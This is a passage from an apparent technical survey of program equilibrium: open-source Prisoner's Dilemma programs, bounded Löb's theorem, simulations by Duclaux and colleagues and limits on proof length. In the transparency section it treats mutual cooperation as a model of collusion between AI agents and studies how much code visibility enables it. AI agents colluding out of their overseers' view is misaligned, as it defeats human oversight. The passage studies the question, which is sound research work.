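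When Peleg's game is repeated, the players can use a schedule that Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues give for a repeated minority game. Player i plays 0 in every round before round i, and then plays 1 forever. In round n, only players 1 to n play 1, and because that number is finite, they all get 1. Every player eventually joins, so each player's long-run average is 1. This is the highest possible average, so the schedule is an exact equilibrium. In the one-shot game with readable code, only finitely many players could get 1.

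The general proof finds a fixed sequence of actions that gives each player almost the highest payoff that the others cannot prevent them from getting. If someone departs from the sequence, the others switch to a punishment. Any gain made before the punishment starts does not count, because no finite number of rounds affects the payoff. The proof's methods do not allow infinitely many players to randomise in the same round, and the punishments never require this.

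An exact equilibrium may not exist even with one player. Suppose a player's payoff is the long-run proportion of rounds in which they play 1, except that the payoff is 0 if that proportion is exactly 1. The player can get 0.99 or 0.999, but some other program would always do slightly better.

Flesch and Solan (2022), in *Repeated Games with Tail-Measurable Payoffs*, give four proofs of the theorem for finitely many players, one of which extends to countably many. They call the case of more general payoffs "largely uncharted". The theorem does not apply to programs that meet only once, because it relies on infinitely many future rounds in which players can punish a deviator.

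### Competition among eight programs

Duclaux and colleagues study stability experimentally in two-player games where players choose from a fixed list of eight programs. Because the list is finite, Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium. The list contains CooperateBot, DefectBot, a FairBot with limited proof length, its mirror image and four programs that run their opponents. One of these four, TitForTatBot, copies what its opponent does against CooperateBot. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1.

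The equilibria fall into three groups. In the first, everyone always cooperates, and in the second, everyone always defects. The third has a single equilibrium, in which both players choose at random among three programs, cooperate 11 times in 18 and each expect a payoff of 1.5. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players use the limited FairBot, the only necessary program, with a probability of at least 1/9.

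Duclaux and colleagues used replicator dynamics to see which equilibrium a population would reach. In this model, programs meet at random, and a program's share grows when it earns more than average. All 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations reached full cooperation. In 955 of them, CooperateBot, the limited FairBot and TitForTatBot survived together, and in eight only the limited FairBot survived.

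Small changes to the setup reduced cooperation. When Duclaux and colleagues added two programs, each designed to defect against one proof-searching program and cooperate with everything else, the proportion of populations reaching full cooperation fell to 97.5%. One of these programs cooperates with DefectBot and defects against the limited FairBot, which gives DefectBot an advantage. The outcomes of two pairings also depend on an unsolved question about proof lengths. When they reversed their assumed answer, 959 of the 1,000 populations reached full cooperation, and the other 41 were still defecting when the simulation ended.

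An equilibrium among eight listed programs may disappear when players can submit any program. In one of the fully cooperative equilibria, a player submits CooperateBot with probability 2/3 and the limited FairBot with probability 1/3. No program on the list averages more than 2 against this mixture. But if the search limit is large enough, a program that defects against CooperateBot's exact code and otherwise acts like the limited FairBot gets 3 from CooperateBot and 2 from FairBot, an average of about 2.67. CooperateBot survived in 962 of the 1,000 simulated populations, so nearly all of them ended in a state that this program could exploit. A pair of limited FairBots remains an equilibrium whatever other programs players can submit, because no program can exploit a FairBot.

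The simulations also cannot be extended directly to an infinite list of programs. Duclaux and colleagues chose starting populations without favouring any program, but no probability distribution gives equal probability to infinitely many programs. In some games, such as matching pennies between modal agents, an infinite list also leaves no equilibrium for a population to reach.

### When players see only part of the code

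Duclaux and colleagues then varied how much the programs know about each other. They treat mutual cooperation as a model of collusion between AI agents, so they wanted to know whether less information would prevent it. Each program receives a list of possible opponents with probabilities, and cooperates if the total probability of the opponents it would cooperate with is high enough. The level of transparency, from 0 to 1, is the fraction of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the list removes.

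In one version, the programs that seem likely are those that act like the real opponent, and in the other, those with similar code. Full cooperation became possible at these levels:

| Probability required for cooperation | Transparency needed, similar actions | Transparency needed, similar code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
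| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Outcomes change abruptly as transparency increases. When programs judge by similar actions and require a probability of 0.8, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, every simulated population reaches full cooperation, although mutual defection remains an equilibrium. Below the thresholds, populations end in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycle among four programs and cooperate about 20% of the time.

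These thresholds depend on what Duclaux and colleagues assumed about proof lengths. Under the other assumption, full cooperation still occurs at high transparency, but it can also appear at low transparency, disappear and then return. The transparency scale also requires a finite list of programs, because it measures uncertainty relative to a starting point at which all eight programs are equally likely.

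Duclaux and colleagues also prove a result that does not depend on these numbers. If both players can always replace their program with one that looks the same to the opponent but takes whatever action they want, then the equilibria without randomisation have exactly the same outcomes as in the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that outcome is mutual defection. They state the result for finite sets of programs, but the proof does not use finiteness.

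Suppose a player can only test how the other's program acts against certain opponents. If there are eight programs, the tests can cover every possible opponent, but if there are infinitely many, any finite series of tests leaves some out, and a program that passes every test can still defect against an untested opponent.

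## What remains when proofs and running time are limited

A program on a real computer has to stop searching for proofs at some point. DupocBot(k), short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is FairBot limited to proofs of at most k symbols. CupodBot(k), short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", has the same limit but cooperates by default.

If k is small, these programs fail to prove even obvious facts. In an example from Critch and colleagues, CupodBot(10) cooperates with DefectBot because no proof that DefectBot defects fits into ten characters. With a limit of a billion characters, around 200,000 pages, CupodBot finds a proof and defects. Most results about limited programs therefore hold only when k is large enough.

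### Löb's theorem with a length limit

Let □ₖφ mean that φ has a proof of at most k symbols, and let lg k be the base-2 logarithm of k, which is roughly the number of binary digits in k. Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for such limited proofs. In the simpler form that Critch and colleagues use, p[k] is a statement about the number k, and f is an increasing computable function. If PA proves that □_f(k) p[k] → p[k] for all k above some number, then there is a threshold above which PA proves p[k] for all k. The theorem has these conditions:

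- The proof system can express every computable function, write the number k in about lg k symbols, and use abbreviations.
- If a proof has ℓ symbols, the system can verify it with another proof whose length is at most a fixed multiple of ℓ.
- f(k) grows faster than lg k, so that it eventually exceeds every fixed multiple of lg k.

Critch and colleagues' definition of the last condition requires only that f(k) exceed some multiple of lg k, which is too weak. Let p[k] be the false statement "k is not equal to k", and let f(k) be a tenth of lg k, rounded down. Writing p[k] takes more than f(k) symbols, so p[k] has no proof that short, and PA can verify this. The theorem's assumption then holds trivially, but its conclusion is false. The slip does not affect DupocBot, for which f(k) is k.

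Two DupocBots cooperate by the same argument as two FairBots, except that the proofs must fit within the limit. Let p[k] be "DupocBot(k) cooperates with its copy", and let L be a length between lg k and k, such as the square of lg k. The self-referring sentence Ψ[k] is now equivalent to □_L Ψ[k] → p[k].

1. Suppose that Ψ[k] has a proof of at most L symbols. A longer proof can verify that one, which proves □_L Ψ[k]. Together, Ψ[k] and □_L Ψ[k] give a proof of p[k].
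2. If k is large, this whole proof has at most k symbols, so DupocBot(k) finds it and cooperates. PA has now shown that □_L Ψ[k] → p[k], which is equivalent to Ψ[k].
3. This argument covers all large k at once, so it is a single general proof of some fixed length. Applying it to a particular k adds only a multiple of lg k symbols.
4. For large k, the total is less than L. Ψ[k] therefore has a proof of at most L symbols, and by line 2 both programs cooperate.

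Critch explains in *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4* that FairBots with different limits m and n also cooperate whenever both limits are large enough, provided that each adds a small allowance for the size of its input. Without the allowance, a program limited to 1,000 symbols could not cooperate with one whose limit is a 2,000-digit number, because just naming the opponent would take more than 1,000 symbols.

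### How large k has to be

A "large enough" limit can require an impossible amount of computation. Critch and colleagues' simplest program tries every string of characters in alphabetical order, and with 100 possible characters there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ strings of length 1,000. But the theorem does not depend on the order of the search, so the programs could try the proof of their own cooperation first and stop almost at once. Critch and colleagues conjecture that two DupocBots with a better search method could run and cooperate on an ordinary computer. Duclaux and colleagues do not test this conjecture. They call the full search impractical, and they prove how the programs would behave rather than running them.

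In September 2026, Levine posed an open problem about proof length. If a system proves □P → P in k symbols, then by Löb's theorem it also proves P, but how many symbols can the shortest proof of P require, given k and the length of P? Levine asks for a polynomial bound with explicit constants for at least one standard system. Its first application would be an explicit threshold above which two copies of the limited FairBot cooperate. Levine also suggests starting with a weak proof system and two specific agents, and tabulating the smallest k at which they cooperate.

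Levine proposes using "the repaired cooperation argument" for the threshold, but the problem statement does not specify what needed repair. The phrase could refer to the growth condition above or to the assumption about the resources needed to verify proofs, though this is a guess.

Duclaux and colleagues replace that assumption with a theorem. In their system, verifying a proof of ℓ symbols takes at most a polynomial of degree 16 in ℓ. This bound is much weaker than a fixed multiple of ℓ, but it is enough because the argument only requires verifying proofs that are very short compared with k. However, the bound does not give a useful threshold. Even if every constant in the argument were 1, k would have to be at least (lg k)¹⁶, which, apart from trivially small values, means k must exceed 10³². The true threshold may be far lower, since the polynomial is only an upper bound.

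### How the limit grows with the group

None of these sources calculates the threshold for a group of n agents, so the estimates here are our own, and they depend on how the agents refer to one another.

Suppose n agents with different source code each cooperate if they find a proof of at most k symbols that all the others cooperate, and otherwise defect. A proof is at least as long as the statement it proves, and this statement must specify n − 1 programs, so k must grow at least in proportion to n for the agents to cooperate. For a thousand programs of 500 symbols each, the statement alone has about half a million symbols, unless the programs' code has a shorter description. If k is smaller than the length of the statement, all the agents defect.

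The proof can easily become longer, because writing out "all the others cooperate" separately for each of the thousand agents takes 999,000 names. A general lemma about dropping one name from a list avoids this. A threshold rule such as "at least 600 of the other 999 cooperate" becomes a list of about 10²⁹⁰ combinations when written without quantifiers, but PA can express it much more briefly by counting.

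If the agents share a template and differ only in their numbers, one general proof can cover groups of every size. Applying it to a group of n agents adds only the symbols needed to write n, which is 20 binary digits for a million agents. If verifying a proof takes a fixed multiple of its length, k then needs to grow only in proportion to lg n. But the agents still have to confirm that the others come from the template. Reading all their code takes time proportional to n, and comparing the text would make the agents sensitive to blank spaces, as CliqueBot is.

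Even with a template, the limit on proof length must depend on n. Suppose more than 2ᵏ agents, numbered from 0, form a ring, and each cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that the next agent cooperates.

1. Writing the number 2ᵏ takes k + 1 binary digits. The agent before agent 2ᵏ therefore cannot find a proof about it, and defects.
2. The agent before that one needs a proof that its neighbour cooperates. This is now false, so if PA proves only truths, there is no such proof and this agent defects too.
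3. The same reasoning continues around the ring, so everyone defects.

On an endless line, everyone defects for the same reason, whatever k is, although the unlimited versions of these agents all cooperate. Adding an allowance to each agent's limit, proportional to the number of digits in its neighbour's number, fixes this. Each agent's search is still finite, though the limits grow without bound along the line. With the allowance, a short proof that everyone cooperates gives each agent a proof about its neighbour that fits within its own limit. By the limited version of Löb's theorem, they all cooperate once k is large enough.

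### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot defects against CupodBot while CupodBot cooperates. The two programs look like mirror images, which suggests that they take opposite actions. But the proof system might treat the symbols for cooperation and defection differently, so swapping them could push a proof over the length limit.

Duclaux and colleagues design their system, S, to exclude this. It consists of PA with two additional symbols, one for each action, and an axiom stating that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it. Swapping the two action symbols throughout a proof therefore gives a proof of the swapped statement with exactly the same length. The conjecture follows:

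1. Swapping the actions everywhere in DupocBot's code gives CupodBot's code, and vice versa.
2. If both programs in a match are swapped, their searches succeed or fail as before and they take the opposite actions.
3. In a match between DupocBot and CupodBot, the swap only makes the players change places. They must therefore take opposite actions.
4. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it is DupocBot that defects and CupodBot that cooperates.

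For every k, CupodBot cooperates and DupocBot defects, but neither finds a proof of what the other does. The level-by-level evaluation gives the same outcome for the unlimited versions from level 1 onwards.

Duclaux and colleagues also correct an example by Critch and colleagues about an agent called DIMCID, which defects if it proves that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's defection. DIMCID defects against every opponent once k is large, even CooperateBot, though Critch and colleagues stated that it cooperates with CooperateBot. If DIMCID provably defects, "if DIMCID cooperates, the opponent defects" is provable too, because its first part is false. DIMCID then finds that proof and defects. Its defection therefore follows from the provability of that defection, so by Löb's theorem it is provable whatever the opponent does.

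The Lean formalisation has about 159,000 lines, and about 96,000 of them prove the bound on the computation needed to verify proofs. AI agents wrote most of it, but readers only have to check that the ten basic definitions mean what they should.

The games in this formalisation have only two players, but its version of Löb's theorem applies to any suitable statement about a number k, so it could also support a proof about a larger group. Someone would first have to formalise that group's programs and their outcomes.

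### Proving that a search will fail

Duclaux and colleagues decide 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs. The other nine depend on whether S has a short enough proof that some statement has no short proof.

One such pairing is DupocBot against CupodTrollBot, a program that cooperates with everyone except CupodBot. CupodTrollBot searches for a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent's code is CupodBot's. No such proof exists for DupocBot, so CupodTrollBot cooperates. DupocBot cooperates in return only if it can prove, also in at most k symbols, that CupodTrollBot's search fails.

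When a particular limited search fails, S can always prove this by checking every candidate, but the proof may be longer than the limit. Duclaux and colleagues show that it sometimes has to be. Their example is a program that searches for a proof in S of at most k symbols that it will defect. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. It cannot find one, because it would then cooperate and S would have proved something false. The program therefore defects. If S could always prove within k symbols that such a search fails, it could also prove within k symbols that this program defects. The program would then find that proof and cooperate, which is a contradiction.

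DupocBot finds the proof it needs about CupodTrollBot only if S has a proof of about k symbols that S contains no contradiction of about that length. Whether such a proof exists is an open problem. If none exists, DupocBot exploits CupodTrollBot.

The same problem affects PrudentBot's second search, which looks for a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot. The unlimited PrudentBot makes this search in PA+1, but Duclaux and colleagues write that for limited programs "there is no stronger system to move to, only a larger budget". They construct a limited version, but whether it cooperates with DupocBot, or even with a copy of itself, depends on the open problem.

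That is true if every program has to search for proofs in S, but a limited PrudentBot could use PA+1 for its second search too. By our own calculation, this would be enough, because PA+1 has a general proof that no PA proof of any length shows DefectBot cooperating, and applying it to a particular limit k adds only a multiple of lg k symbols. For large k, this PrudentBot would therefore cooperate with DupocBot and with its own copy, and still defect against CooperateBot. But programs that made all their searches in PA+1 would face the original problem again when they met one another.

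### Programs that contain neural networks

All the programs in these theorems are short. Proofs about large neural networks may be out of reach, in which case the theorems would have little bearing on agents built from them. A network with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each takes 1.6 trillion bits to write down, so even a statement that includes it in full is enormous. More seriously, there may be no known reason for its behaviour that a proof could use. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge a gap between their programs and large language models.

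Critch and colleagues argue that agents don't need to search for formal proofs to reason this way. An agent must be able to represent numbers and computable functions, derive beliefs from other beliefs, and represent those derivations and the resources they require. If they are right, a neural network could reason about a simple opponent, but the network itself would be no easier to reason about.

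A better reply is that only part of an agent needs to be verifiable. A short program could choose between cooperation and defection, and use a neural network only for other tasks. Other agents could then prove how the program acts without analysing the network's weights. DupocBots encourage this design, because an opponent gains nothing by cooperating in a way that they cannot verify. But if the network decides whether to cooperate, other agents still have to analyse its weights.

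*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) argues more generally that research could plausibly produce AI systems that have quantitative safety guarantees and remain competitive with systems that lack them. This argument supports attempting the research, but it does not supply the missing proofs.

Agents could also use partial information, as in the transparency experiments. Duclaux and colleagues suggest that tools for studying networks' internal workings could reveal relevant facts about them. However, their partial-information DupocBot can cooperate with a defector, since its actual opponent may not be one of the programs it considers likely. Levine suggests that agents could assign probabilities to statements they have not yet proved. But Löb's theorem can then fail, so the usual proof of cooperation would no longer work.

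Critch and colleagues offer a compromise, an agent that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. For large k, two such agents both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 0.9 if q is 0.95. Each agent still needs a proof, though only about a probability. A larger group needs a higher q. By the same calculation, q would have to be 0.9999 to guarantee a probability of at least 0.9 that a thousand agents all cooperate.
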